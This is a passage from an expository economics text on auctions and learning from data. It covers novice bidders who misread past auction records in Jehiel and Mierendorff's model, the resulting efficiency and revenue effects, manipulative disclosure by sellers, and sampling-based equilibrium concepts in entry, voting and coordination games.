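The table shows how a novice with a forecast of 0.7 bids when the forecasts are more or less closely related.

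| Chance that the two forecasts are identical | Correct bid | Novice among novices | Novice among rational bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £700 | £700 | £700 |
| 50% | £700 | £778 | £819 |
| 90% | £700 | £832 | £962 |
| Approaching 100% | £700 | £845 | £1,000 |

The errors for low forecasts mirror those for high forecasts, so novices bid too little instead of too much. With a forecast of 0.3 and a 50% chance of identical forecasts, a novice should bid £300 but bids £222 among novices and £181 among rational bidders. In the records, high bids go with success and low bids with failure. A novice with a high forecast is deciding whether to beat high bids and so raises their bid, while a novice with a low forecast is deciding whether to beat low bids and so cuts theirs. At a forecast of exactly one half, the novice bids correctly.

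In both cases the novice counts the same news twice. The rival's bid goes with the bidder's success only because both reflect the crowd, and the novice's forecast already includes the crowd. This is easiest to see when the forecasts are always identical and everyone is a novice. The bid is then

b = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

which would be the right probability if two independent forecasts of the same event both came out at s.

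A novice makes a smaller error against other novices, because they exaggerate too. A bid of £778 comes from a rival with a forecast of 0.7 if the rivals are novices, but 0.778 if they are rational, and the higher forecast is better news about the crowd. A novice facing rational rivals therefore bids more. That higher bid ties with rivals who have still better forecasts, so the novice raises it again, and so on up to £819. If the forecasts are always identical and the rivals are rational, the bid rises to £1,000 for any forecast above one half and falls to zero for any forecast below it.

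Jehiel and Mierendorff also solve a smoother example, in which forecasts are usually close but never perfectly correlated. Novices' errors again grow with the correlation and with the share of rational bidders, but their bids no longer jump from zero to £1,000. One sentence in the published paper reverses the two values of λ and so implies that novices' errors are smaller when more bidders are rational, but the paper's formulas and graphs show the opposite.

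The mistake costs a novice little. With a forecast of 0.7 and a rational rival, bidding £819 instead of £700 matters only when the rival bids between those amounts, which happens about 6% of the time. The novice loses about £3.50 per auction on average, out of the £122.50 that the correct bid would earn. The novice expects to earn about £180, which is a much larger error. Repeat bidders who recorded their forecasts alongside their results would discover this, but each novice bids only once.

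In a 2021 draft, Jehiel and Mierendorff point out that bidders less sophisticated than novices, who know only their expected value or can't work out how rivals' bids relate to values, would bid correctly in a second-price auction. Novices also bid correctly if the forecasts are independent, and almost correctly if forecasts are nearly always close to 0 or 1, because such forecasts leave little doubt for the rival's bid to resolve.

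### The reverse of the cursed bidder's mistake

A fully cursed bidder assumes that, given their own information, the rival's bid is independent of the bidder's own value. This is true in the kiosk auction, so a fully cursed caterer would bid £700. The novice instead assumes that, given their own value, the rival's bid is independent of the novice's own information.

The novice's assumption would be true if two oil companies were bidding for a field worth the same to both, and each had drilled its own test well. The rival's bid would then contain information about the field, and the novice's estimate would be correct because, for any given amount of oil, the errors in the two tests are unrelated. Novices treat a private-value auction as if the rival knew something about the novice's value, whereas cursed bidders treat every auction as if values were private.

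Jehiel and Mierendorff note that economists who study auction data often struggle to decide whether values are private or common. In a 2023 version of the paper, they add that private values may be a better fit even for oil leases if each bidder's information concerns only its own costs.

### A wrong model or a plain use of data

Jehiel and Mierendorff offer two readings of the novice's assumption. In the first, the novice has a misspecified model of the world and believes that the rival observes a noisy signal of something that depends partly on the novice's own value and partly on an unrelated random factor, and that the errors in the two signals are independent. The novice has no fixed idea of how the rival's value depends on the novice's or how the rival bids, and learns from the records.

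A Bayesian with this model ends up with the same estimate as the novice. In the model, the forecast and the rival's bid are independent given the value, so, as in the proof for analogy-based equilibrium, the best-fitting distribution of the rival's bids at each value is the recorded one. A data-driven equilibrium is therefore a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which rational bidders have correct models and novices have this wrong one. It is also an analogy-based equilibrium in which novices sort past auctions by their own realised value. The novices' model can be drawn as a causal graph with arrows from the value to the forecast and to the rival's bid.

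In the second reading, the novice has no theory of the auction. Like a statistician, they measure how the observed variables move together without modelling the unobserved ones. Assuming independence is then the easiest way to combine two sets of data, one linking forecasts to values and the other linking values to rivals' bids.

The two readings lead to the same bids, but the records can contradict only the first, because the statistician in the second makes no claim about where past bids came from. In the misspecified model, the two bids in a past auction are related only through the bidder's own value. If everyone is rational and half of all pairs of forecasts are identical, this model predicts a correlation of 1/6 between the two bids. The actual correlation is 1/2, and half the auctions end in exact ties. A novice who compared the two columns of bids would see that something was wrong,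 but Berk-Nash equilibrium doesn't allow for such doubts.

### How reasonable is the independence assumption?

The strongest argument for the assumption is that people tend not to believe in connections for which they have no evidence. *News and Archival Information in Games* (Spiegler, 2018) builds a general theory on this idea. Its players know only some of the relationships between variables and fill in the rest by maximum entropy. If they know how A relates to B and how B relates to C, they treat A and C as unrelated once B is fixed. The novice makes the same assumption, with the forecast as A, the value as B and the rival's bid as C. Jehiel prefers simplicity to maximum entropy as a general argument, but here both lead to the same assumption.

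Spiegler says that no rule for filling such gaps is canonical, and one of his examples shows how badly this rule can mislead people. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In some rounds both players have complete records. In the others, each sees how pairs of past players moved but can't match the other player's moves to the records that player had. In one equilibrium, players with complete records defect and players with partial records cooperate. The partial records show that cooperators always met cooperators, so players who rely on them conclude that their own cooperation makes the other player cooperate. They mistake the effect of a hidden common cause for a direct connection, as novice bidders do when the crowd raises both their own chances and the rival's bid.

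A serious objection is that the novice could just as easily have made the correct assumption, that the rival's bid adds no information beyond the novice's own forecast. This is also an independence assumption, is no harder to state, and fits the records equally well. Jehiel and Mierendorff discuss this alternative in the 2023 version and reply that such a novice would still not bid optimally in general, because the novice wouldn't know how the rival bids given the novice's own forecast. This is a good reply for first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on the rival's likely bids. But in a second-price auction the novice doesn't need to know how the rival bids, and the alternative assumption leads straight to the correct bid.

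The records also contain the bids of past bidders in the novice's own position, which novices don't use. Suppose all past bidders were rational, and a novice looks only at auctions in which the bidder in their position bid £700. In these auctions, the rival's bids follow the same distribution whether the £700 bidder's value was £1,000 or zero. If the novice also assumes that higher forecasts lead to higher bids, they can use the bid in place of the missing forecast, and can see from the records that the rival's bid gives no further information about the value. The 2021 draft concedes that a more sophisticated novice could reason this way when there are only two possible values, and would then bid like a rational bidder.

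This reasoning fails with three or more possible values, because different signals can lead to the same bid. A caterer who is certain that the licence is worth £500 and one who sees an even chance of £1,000 or nothing both bid £500 in a second-price auction. The test is also less precise when the records mix rational bidders and novices, since a bid of £778 may come from a forecast of 0.778 or from a lower one that a novice has exaggerated. Jehiel and Mierendorff add that a novice can't tell whether a past bid reflected the bidder's information or their way of reasoning.

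The assumption is therefore most convincing for newcomers who face complicated values and have little idea how others bid, and least convincing in the two-value example, which is the easiest to solve. Jehiel and Mierendorff don't claim that it is the only plausible way to use the records. In the 2021 draft they call the choice between ways of using them an empirical question and hope for experiments.

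### Records that leave out more

The records so far have listed what the licence was worth to both bidders, but the losing caterer never ran the kiosk, so nobody saw how well it would have done. Jehiel and Mierendorff show that even very imprecise estimates are enough, as long as they are right on average given the bids and the winner's value. If observers put the loser's chance of success at 40%, the novice can count the case as 0.4 of a success and 0.6 of a failure. Over many auctions, this produces the same distributions H(b | v) as the true values would, and so the same bids.

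Missing bids distort a novice's bidding more. The 2021 draft considers records that show only the winning bid and both values. A naive novice might treat past rivals' winning bids as typical of all their bids. Suppose that forecasts are independent and past bidders were rational, so that a novice with complete records would bid correctly. With winning bids alone, a novice with a forecast of 0.7 bids £727, one with a forecast of 0.6 bids only £500, and one with a forecast of 0.5 or less bids nothing. A past rival's bid appears in these records only if it beat the bidder's own. When the recorded rival bid is low, the bidder must have bid even less and had a poor forecast. The novice wrongly infers that low rival bids predict failure.

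A more careful novice could estimate the missing bids by assuming that the two bids are independent for given values. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they study several causes of death but can observe only the one that comes first. This novice would bid correctly when the forecasts are independent, but not when they are correlated.

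## Efficiency and revenue when some bidders are novices

A novice's errors in the kiosk auction cost the novice only a few pounds. The festival may care more about whether the licence goes to the caterer who values it most.

### Does the better caterer win?

Jehiel and Mierendorff call an auction efficient if the object always goes to the bidder with the higher expected value at the time of bidding. The definition uses expected values because nobody knows yet how the kiosk will do. If a caterer with a forecast of 0.6 wins the licence over one with 0.7, the outcome is inefficient even if the winner's kiosk then does well.

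With rational bidders, a second-price auction is efficient however closely the forecasts are related, because each caterer bids their expected value. The kiosk auction is also efficient if both caterers are novices, since they exaggerate by the same rule and the one with the higher forecast still bids more.

An auction can be inefficient when a novice meets a rational bidder. Suppose again that half of all pairs of forecasts are identical and nearly all bidders are rational. A novice with a forecast of 0.7 bids £819 and beats a rational rival with a forecast of 0.8, who bids £800. The licence then goes to a caterer for whom it is worth £100 less on average. Averaged over all possible forecasts, an auction between one novice and one rational bidder loses about £1.80 of the £583 that an efficient auction would achieve.

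That loss is small, but Jehiel and Mierendorff prove that a second-price auction with both kinds of bidder always loses some efficiency if the forecasts are correlated at all. The auction is efficient only if novices bid their forecasts, as rational bidders do. A novice does this only if each rival bid is as common in the records of successful kiosks as in those of failures. Bidders who faced a rival with a forecast of 0.9 would then need the same average forecast as bidders who faced a rival with 0.2, and likewise for every other pair of rival forecasts, so the correlation would have to be zero.

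In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so everyone bids below their expected value, by an amount that depends on what they believe about the rival's bid. Jehiel and Mierendorff again state that the symmetric equilibrium is inefficient when forecasts are correlated and both kinds of bidder are present. In their proof, they suppose that both kinds use the same bidding rule and compare how steeply it must rise for each kind. They then require the two expressions for the slope to agree at every conceivable bid, although they only need to agree at the equilibrium bid. The proof therefore does not rule out exceptional distributions in which the two kinds bid alike, though this would be very unlikely.

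### How the losses and the revenue vary

To see how the losses vary, Jehiel and Mierendorff simulate second-price auctions in which the joint density of the two forecasts is proportional to

(1 − |s₁ − s₂|)^α

At α = 0 the forecasts are independent, and as α grows they become nearly identical. Efficiency is the expected value the auction achieves as a share of the highest achievable value.

Efficiency is U-shaped in the share λ of rational bidders, and the auction is fully efficient when all bidders are rational or all are novices. Efficiency is also U-shaped in the correlation between forecasts. Novices make no mistakes when forecasts are independent. When forecasts are nearly identical, novices' mistakes are large but barely reduce efficiency, because both caterers have almost the same expected value.

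If the correlation is weak (α = 1), the seller earns more when more bidders are rational. In the kiosk example, if half of all pairs of forecasts are identical, the seller receives £417 on average from two rational bidders and about £403 from two novices. Novices' high bids are higher than those of rational bidders, and their low bids are lower. The seller receives the lower of the two bids, so the reduction in low bids matters more.

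When the correlation is strong (α = 10 or 20), revenue is U-shaped in the share of rational bidders. The extreme case of identical forecasts helps to explain why. In that case, two bidders of the same kind make the same bid, which averages £500 whether they are rational or novices, because novices' errors above and below one half cancel out. If a rational bidder meets a novice, the seller gets the forecast when it is above one half and the novice's lower bid when it is below, so the average is less than £500. Rational bidders gain because they win at a low price when the novice is pessimistic, whereas they would compete away their profit against each other.

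The first-price auction is harder to analyse, and Jehiel and Mierendorff could compute its equilibrium only when all bidders are novices or none are. In both cases the second-price auction brings in more revenue if forecasts are correlated. When all bidders are novices, the revenue gap widens as the correlation rises. Novices with low forecasts bid too little in either format, and in a first-price auction this lets novices with high forecasts bid less as well.

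They estimate what happens when a few novices join an otherwise rational population. They assume two possible values and α = 1.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.45 between the forecasts. One bidder follows the rational strategy, and the other responds as a novice to records that rational bidders produced. As the share of rational bidders falls from one, efficiency falls at a rate of 0.0088 in the second-price auction and 0.0035 in the first-price auction. If 1% of bidders were novices, the efficiency loss on a licence worth up to £1,000 would be about 9p per second-price auction and 3.5p per first-price auction.

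So the format that is ideal for rational bidders does worse in this numerical example. In the 2023 version of their paper, Jehiel and Mierendorff note that the ranking can be reversed in other cases, and they doubt that a general comparison is possible.

### Why no simple auction is efficient

Could the festival design a better auction? The main theorem covers almost every common format. In these auctions, each bidder submits one number and the higher number wins, possibly after the seller applies a bonus to one bidder's bids. Winner and loser may both pay, and their payments may depend on both bids. Payments vary smoothly with the bids and never fall when a bidder raises their own bid. Bidders can stay away and pay nothing.

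*If the object has three or more possible values and the population contains both rational bidders and novices, then for generic distributions of signals no such auction has an efficient equilibrium.*

"Generic" means nearly all, in a topological sense. The theorem may fail for some distributions, but an arbitrarily small change to any of them can produce one for which it holds.

The proof starts from the requirement that, for efficiency, the bidder with the higher expected value must win, whatever else differs between the two. Bids must therefore depend only on expected value, apart from a bonus that treats the two bidders differently and that rescaling can remove.

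This is a severe restriction when there are three possible values. Caterer A, who is certain that the licence is worth £500, must bid the same as caterer B, who sees an even chance of £1,000 or nothing. But A and B have different signals, and because signals are correlated, they also have different beliefs about the rival.

In a first-price auction these beliefs affect the best bid. Suppose A and B both bid £400 and expect to win half the time. Raising the bid by £10 costs £5 on average, but it also wins the auctions in which the rival bids between £400 and £410, each for a profit of about £100. If A thinks the rival bids in that range 5% of the time, the expected gain is £5, which equals the cost, so A stays at £400. If B thinks the chance is 2%, the expected gain is only £2, so B prefers to bid less.

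The hardest part of the proof shows that a payment rule generally cannot offset these differences by making a higher bid cost more against some rivals than against others. For one bid to suit all bidders with an expected value of £500, the mix of signals among those whose rival also has an expected value of £500 must be a weighted average of the mixes at all levels of the rival's expected value. Since infinitely many signals have the same expected value, this requirement amounts to infinitely many conditions. Jehiel and Mierendorff adapt a 2017 theorem by Alia Gizatulina and Martin Hellwig to show that almost no distribution meets them.

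The only solution is to make the chance of a tie irrelevant, so that a bidder who ties is indifferent between winning and losing at every bid. The loser then pays nothing and the winner pays the rival's expected value, which is effectively a second-price auction. The same argument shows that when all bidders are rational, the second-price auction is the only format of this type that is efficient for generic distributions.

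But the second-price auction, the only format that suits rational bidders, fails with novices because they misbid. Novices whose signal leaves only the highest and lowest values possible bid their expected value only if every rival bid is equally common in the records for both values. Generic distributions violate this condition.

The proof doesn't work with two possible values, because the forecast then determines both the expected value and the beliefs about the rival. Jehiel and Mierendorff leave open whether some payment rule could lead both kinds of bidder to bid alike in that case. They expect the theorem to hold with more than two bidders but haven't proved it. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, and a seller might reasonably accept one as small as that in the kiosk example.

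### Relaxing the assumptions

The result still holds if observers systematically misjudge how well the losing caterer would have done. This changes novices' bids, but only a very special bias would make them correct. The result also holds if novices receive less precise signals than rational bidders. In the 2021 draft, Jehiel and Mierendorff add that it holds if the records show only winning bids. Other kinds of poorly informed bidder would make efficiency even harder to achieve, since one auction would have to suit them all.

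Precise signals remove the problem, because novices who nearly know their value bid close to it in a second-price auction. The theorem therefore matters most when firms bid without knowing the value well, as with long contracts.

A seller could also ask bidders for more than one number, including their beliefs about the rival, since for generic distributions bidders with different signals hold different beliefs. Under payment rules known as scoring rules, a bidder pays nothing on average for reporting these beliefs truthfully and a positive amount for reporting any others. The 2021 draft left open whether such a scheme could achieve efficiency here. According to the published paper, it could approximate any allocation the seller wants.

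Such a scheme would require the seller to know the distribution of signals and exactly how novices turn records into beliefs. It would also fail if there were many kinds of novice, some of whom held the same beliefs despite having different signals. Jehiel and Mierendorff regard such schemes as fragile, and few sellers could meet these requirements.

### Choosing what to publish

A simpler remedy may be to publish less in the records. If the festival published past bids but not how the kiosks did, novices would see no link between the rival's bids and their own value that they could misread. Novices who saw no reason to assume such a link would bid their forecasts in a second-price auction, which would then be efficient. This works only if the values don't become public in some other way. It would also be a bad policy for oil leases with a common value, where the link is real and bidders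 need to know it.

A seller who wants revenue may prefer to publish records that mislead bidders. *Manipulative Auction Design* (Jehiel 2010, published in *Theoretical Economics* in 2011) studies sellers who choose which facts about past auctions to disclose. In the model, bidders know their own values and the values are independent, but some kinds of bidder tend to have higher values than others. New bidders arrive for each auction, and the seller publishes all past bids without saying which kind of bidder made them. Each bidder therefore assumes that the rival's bid follows the distribution of all past bids. This is an analogy-based expectation equilibrium in which all bidders belong to one class.

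For example, suppose an established firm that values an object at about £1,000 always competes with a newcomer that values it at about £600. In a second-price auction the firm pays about £600. A first-price auction with full records would bring in about the same, because the firm would see that newcomers never bid more. With anonymous records, the firm thinks that it faces another established firm half the time. It bids between £600 and £800, and on average about £723. A footnote in the paper gives a lower figure, equivalent to £700 here, but it leaves out part of the gain in the paper's own formula:

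Gain over the second-price auction = ¼ ∫ (1 + β′(v)) (F₁(v) − F₂(v))² dv

Here F₁(v) and F₂(v) are the probabilities that each bidder's value is at most v, and β is the bidding rule that both use. The gain is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The auction is also efficient, because both bidders respond to the same record and so bid the same when their values are the same. With rational bidders, no efficient auction could earn more than the second-price auction.

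With more than two bidders, anonymous records still produce an efficient outcome but not always more revenue. If two established firms compete with one newcomer, a second-price auction already earns nearly £1,000, and anonymous records lower the firms' first-price bids by making them think their rivals are weaker. If the seller publishes only the winning bids, without names, the first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction for any number of bidders. Releasing winning bids is common, and *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) describes its purpose as helping participants strategise.

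Sellers can raise revenue further by pooling bid records from different auction formats. In Jehiel's construction, the seller nearly always uses a version of the auction that would earn the most from rational bidders, occasionally uses a first-price auction with a minimum price, and publishes the bids without showing which format each came from. By rescaling the bids in the usual format, the seller can make the pooled record look so competitive that bidders in the first-price auction bid almost their full values. Average revenue then exceeds the most that any auction could earn from rational bidders.

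The seller still can't collect the bidders' full values in every auction. The manipulation works only if first-price auctions are rare, since bidders would otherwise see mostly bids from that format and learn what they need to bid. Jehiel proves that the seller always collects less than the full values if bidders can refuse to pay more than their value, payments rise with bids, and the seller's own value lies within the range of the bidders' values.

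If bidders couldn't withdraw after the auction, the seller could offer them bets on one another's bids that look attractive in the pooled records, and could earn an unlimited amount. If the seller could hire fake bidders at no cost, their bids would dominate the records, and the seller could earn close to the bidders' full values. Jehiel suggests this is a good reason to make fake bidding illegal.

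The argument depends on bidders adopting the simplest theory that fits the records. The correct belief fits anonymous records too, so the Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. Jehiel cites an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which strong and weak bidders bid more alike than Nash equilibrium predicts. This is consistent with Jehiel's theory but doesn't show that the subjects were pooling records. In a 2008 paper on first-price auctions with correlated private values, Esponda found that limiting what bidders learn about past bids never lowers revenue. That result covers only equilibria in which all bidders use the same strategy.

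Two more recent papers on bidders with wrong beliefs treat the beliefs as given. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) studies mechanisms in which information about participants' actions can leak. A seller who wants efficiency doesn't need to know the participants' wrong beliefs if the mechanism is leakage-proof, but a seller who wants the most revenue needs to know them in detail. In *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement* (2026), the seller knows both the true distribution of the buyers' values and what each buyer wrongly believes about the others, and chooses the payments accordingly. Those beliefs don't respond to the bids that the payments produce, whereas in Jehiel's model a seller who changes the auction also changes the records from which later bidders learn.

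## Equilibrium when players see only a small sample of past play

Novice bidders make mistakes because they misread the records, which are long enough to rule out chance errors. Most people have far fewer observations. A commuter who judges how busy the roads will be by asking two colleagues how they travel will be misled if both happen to cycle, even without any mistaken theory about traffic. Several equilibrium concepts describe play when everyone relies on a few observations of what others did.

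### Trying each action once

Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, studied players who know little more than which actions are open to them. A newcomer to a town, for example, drives each route to work once and then keeps to the fastest. Let α(a) be the share of people who take action a. In an S(1)-equilibrium, for every action a,

α(a) = the probability that a does best when a player tries every action once

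The player meets a different opponent in each trial, and each opponent takes an action with the probabilities in α. If actions tie, the tie counts equally for each of them. In equilibrium, new arrivals choose actions in the same proportions as existing players, so the proportions stay constant. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

In one of their examples, two people own two books each. Each book is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. Both decide at the same time how many books to give away, with no promise of anything in return. Each book given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1 whatever the other person does, so the only Nash equilibrium is to give nothing. Giving nothing is also an S(1)-equilibrium, but there is another in which about 52% of people give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both.

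People give in this equilibrium because they try each action on a different partner. Someone might give both books to a generous partner and end up with 6, then keep both books when meeting a mean partner and end up with 2. Giving therefore seems better, although the difference came from the partners. Everyone benefits from this mistake, since people get about 3.4 on average instead of 2.

In an S(K)-equilibrium, each player tries every action K times and picks the one with the highest total payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that as K grows, any limit of these equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, so in this game people end up giving nothing and earning 2. However, some Nash equilibria are not such limits. An equilibrium in which everybody takes the same action can be a limit only if that action is the unique best response to some behaviour of the opponent.

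### Asking a few other people

Players who understand the game can sample other people's actions instead of their own payoffs. In what Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) call sampling equilibrium, each player sees what k others do, assumes the whole population acts in the same proportions, and best-responds. Such a player would never give a book away, because giving is not a best response to any sample.

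They apply the concept to an election with a left, a centre and a right candidate, in which each voter asks two others how they will vote. A supporter of the left who finds one vote for the centre and one for the right concludes that those two are tied and votes for the centre. Supporters of the right do the same when they find one vote for the centre and one for the left, while supporters of the centre always vote for it. If the left and right have equally many supporters, the centre wins whenever more than one voter in seven supports it. At exactly one in seven, two ninths of the left's and right's supporters switch to the centre, and each candidate gets a third of the vote.

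Salant and Cherry (2020), in *Statistical Inference in Games*, let players draw more careful inferences from their samples. An inference procedure is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate, which is a probability distribution over the share of people who take an action. The only requirement is that the estimate goes up when more people in the sample take the action. Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood both qualify. In a sampling equilibrium with statistical inference, players apply the procedure to k observations and best-respond to the estimate, and the resulting share who take the action equals the share in the population they sampled.

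Suppose that people decide whether to drive to work. The benefit of driving varies evenly across people between 0 and 1, and the cost of congestion is f(α) when a share α drives. Let F(j/k) be the cost that a person expects after finding j drivers among k people. People whose benefit is below F(j/k) stay at home, and because benefits are evenly spread, their share is also F(j/k). In equilibrium, therefore,

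1 − α = Σⱼ P(j drivers among k people) × F(j/k)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls from 1 to 0. The right side rises, because people who see more drivers in their samples expect more congestion. The two sides are equal at exactly one value of α, so there is one equilibrium for any sample size and any inference procedure, if the cost is continuous, increases with α and stays between 0 and 1.

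Suppose inference is unbiased, which Salant and Cherry define as the average of each person's estimate equalling the share in the sample. If each additional driver adds more congestion than the last, fewer people drive than in Nash equilibrium, because overestimating the traffic raises the expected cost by more than underestimating it lowers the cost. With a cost of α⁴, for example, about 72% of people drive in Nash equilibrium. When people take the sample share at face value, 50% drive with a sample of one, 60% with two and 64% with three. If each additional driver adds less congestion than the last, more people drive than in Nash equilibrium, and if the cost is a straight line, the same share drives as in Nash equilibrium. Bayesian updating from an ordinary prior isn't unbiased, so these results don't cover it.

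A seller may prefer customers with small samples, just as sellers in Jehiel's model gain from records that mislead bidders. In one of Salant and Cherry's examples, a monopolist sells a status good that loses its appeal when other people own it. The highest profit is 0.06 if customers know how many people buy, but 0.17 if each customer has asked only one other person, because those who happen to ask a non-buyer think the good is exclusive.

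### An entry game

A larger sample always brings the outcome closer to Nash equilibrium in the driving example, but not in every game. Suppose many traders decide each week whether to set up a stall at a fair. A trader who goes earns 0.4 minus the share of traders who go, and one who stays away earns nothing. Going is therefore profitable only if fewer than 40% go, and the Nash share is 40%, at which everyone is indifferent.

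Now suppose each trader asks k others, chosen at random, what they did last week, and treats the sample share as the true share. With k = 1, a trader goes if the trader they asked stayed away, so the share x satisfies x = 1 − x, which gives 0.5. With k = 2, one stall among two traders is 50%, so a trader goes only if neither went. Then x = (1 − x)², which gives 0.382. With k = 3, one stall among three is only 33%, so a trader goes if none or one of them went. Then x = (1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)², which gives 0.5 again.

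| Traders asked | A trader goes if the number who went is | Share who go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, or after a coin toss if 2 | 0.441 |
| 6 | 0 to 2 | 0.447 |
| 7 | 0 to 2 | 0.406 |
| 100 | 0 to 39, or after a coin toss if 40 | 0.411 |

With five traders, two stalls are exactly 40%, and the table assumes that indifferent traders toss a coin. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) treats ties the same way in its definition of action-sampling equilibrium.

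The path is uneven because a small sample can show only a few different shares. A sample of two can show 0%, 50% or 100%, so a limit of 40% has the same effect as a limit of zero. A sample of three can also show 33%, which makes a sample that favours going more likely. If 40% of traders went, a sample of two would favour going 36% of the time and a sample of three 65% of the time. All traders earn the same from going, so they all switch at the same sample share. In Salant and Cherry's model benefits differ, so at almost any estimate some trader is indifferent, and the steps disappear. If the traders' benefits were evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the cost were still the share who go, the sampling share would equal the Nash share for every k.

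The steps get smaller as k grows, but the share stays slightly above 0.40. If exactly 40% of traders went, about half of all large samples would show less than 40%, so half of the traders would go. The share who go must therefore be high enough that only about 40% of samples show less than 40%. For large k, the share is roughly 0.40 + 0.124/√k, so traders need to ask four times as many people to halve the gap. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, derives the general formula as a limiting case of a model in which players also choose with some randomness.

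Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published experiments in 2008 on two-player games with two actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players mix. According to *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021), payoff-sampling and action-sampling equilibrium both predicted behaviour in these experiments better than Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. The sample size is a free parameter, which gives the sampling concepts an advantage over Nash equilibrium in fitting the data, but quantal response equilibrium has a free parameter too.

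### Bidding from a handful of past bids

In laboratory first-price auctions, people usually bid more than risk-neutral bidders would in Nash equilibrium. *Playing like an Econometrician* (Rezende, 2009) suggests that this is because they estimate their rivals' bids from too few examples. In a best-response-to-estimate equilibrium, each bidder sees a sample of bids, estimates the distribution they came from and best-responds to the estimate. The resulting bids must have the same distribution as the one sampled.

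Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. In Nash equilibrium each bids half their value, so bids are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Rezende's bidders know that bids are evenly spread but not over what range, and they use the lowest and highest bids in their sample as the limits. A bidder who has seen bids of 1, 2.5 and 4 thinks that a bid b between 1 and 4 wins with probability (b − 1)/3. With a value of 6, this bidder maximises (6 − b)(b − 1)/3 and bids 3.5 instead of 3. With a value of 9, they bid 4 instead of 4.5, because they think 4 is sure to win.

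A small sample almost never contains the lowest or highest possible bid. Bidders with low or middle values therefore tend to overestimate the bids they have to beat, while those with the highest values think they can win with less. Rezende calculates that overbidding has the larger effect on the average bid for every sample size from 3 to 20. He also considers bidders who add their own value to the sample because a rival might have the same value and bid close to it. These bidders never bid less than in Nash equilibrium.

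| Bids in the sample | Average bid | Average bid if bidders add their own value to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.35 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.66 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Rezende compares these figures with 600 bids from an experiment by I. Guarino in which 40 subjects played 15 rounds each. About 83% of the bids were above the Nash bid, and the average was 3.45. In the theory, only bidders who add their own value to a sample of two bid that much. The theory predicts the pattern of bids better than their size. In the data, as in the theory, nobody bid more than their value, some bid exactly their value, especially when it was low, and bids varied more at higher values. However, subjects with low values bid less than the theory implies, and those with high values bid more.

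Risk aversion is the best-known alternative explanation. A bidder who dislikes risk gives up some profit to make winning more likely. But Guarino paid subjects in lottery tickets, so that a larger profit meant a better chance of winning a prize. Anyone who maximises expected utility should then bid as if they didn't mind risk. The subjects still overbid, so risk aversion of this kind can't be the whole explanation unless the lottery payments failed to work as intended.

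Another explanation is that mistakes cost too little for subjects to avoid them. Subjects bid about 65% of their value on average. Against a rival who plays the Nash equilibrium, bidding 65% of one's value instead of 50% reduces expected profit by only 9% for most values. But bidding 35% reduces it by the same amount, so weak incentives don't explain why most of the mistakes are in the same direction. Sampling explains the direction, and so do a taste for winning and a tendency to underestimate one's chances. Showing subjects more past bids could separate these explanations. If sampling is the cause, overbidding should shrink once subjects have seen more than about five past bids, whereas overbidding caused by a taste for winning would not.

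### Errors that more data removes

Sampling error shrinks as players see more past play. Salant and Cherry call an inference procedure consistent if its estimate approaches the sample share as the sample grows, and they prove that with such a procedure the equilibrium share approaches the Nash share. Berk's theorem implies that errors from a misspecified model remain even as the sample grows.

In the fair example, suppose that traders who went are twice as likely to be asked as those who stayed away, because they are easier to find, and that nobody allows for this. If a share x of traders went, a trader who asks a very large number of people finds that a share 2x/(1 + x) of them went. This equals 40% when x is 25%, so the share who go settles at 25%, and asking even more people would not change that. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in the sense of Esponda and Pouzo, provided that traders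 see only what others did and not how much a stall earned. Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge that real voters have a similar problem, since the people they know tend to share their views.

Traders who treat a skewed sample as fair all make the same mistake, so their estimates agree. Traders with small fair samples disagree with one another, but would come close to the truth if they pooled their samples. Their errors matter only because the choices of those who underestimate the crowd and those who overestimate it don't cancel out.

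Sampling error can still persist if players never get larger samples. Salant and Cherry suggest that the sample may represent the few past occasions a person can remember, in which case decades of experience need not make it larger. Players may also choose their sample size. In *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*, Gonçalves (2020) studies players who gather information about their opponents step by step.

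### Samples and conventions

Researchers have recently studied how sampling affects games in which people want to do what others do. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, and app A is the better choice if more than 40% of the others use it. Everybody using A and everybody using B are both Nash equilibria. If each person asks two others which app they use, A looks better whenever at least one of them uses it. When a small share x of people use A, nearly 2x of those who ask will find an A user and choose A, so the share grows until everybody uses A.

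It is therefore a steady state for everyone to use B, but a few users of A are enough to upset it. In *Statistical inference in games*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025) find more generally that when players draw unbiased conclusions from samples, even equilibria in which each player's action is strictly the best can be upset in this way. Osawa proves a related result for players who respond to the sample with some randomness. If seeing one user of A in a sample of k people is enough to make A at least as good as B, there is only one equilibrium, and almost everyone uses A in it when the randomness is small. In the example, this condition holds for samples of one or two.

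According to *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), behaviour converges to coordination if everybody has the same sample size, but miscoordination often persists if some people rely on small samples and others on large ones. Suppose that people are choosing between two apps, A and B, and that 60% of them ask two others while 40% know almost exactly how many use each app. If a third of people use A, those with large samples see that this is below the 40% needed to make A the better choice, so they choose B. Of those who ask two others, 5/9 find at least one user of A and choose A, which is a third of the whole population. If the share rises or falls slightly, it returns to a third, so both apps can stay in use indefinitely. If everybody asked two others, A would take over, and if everybody knew the true share, B would.

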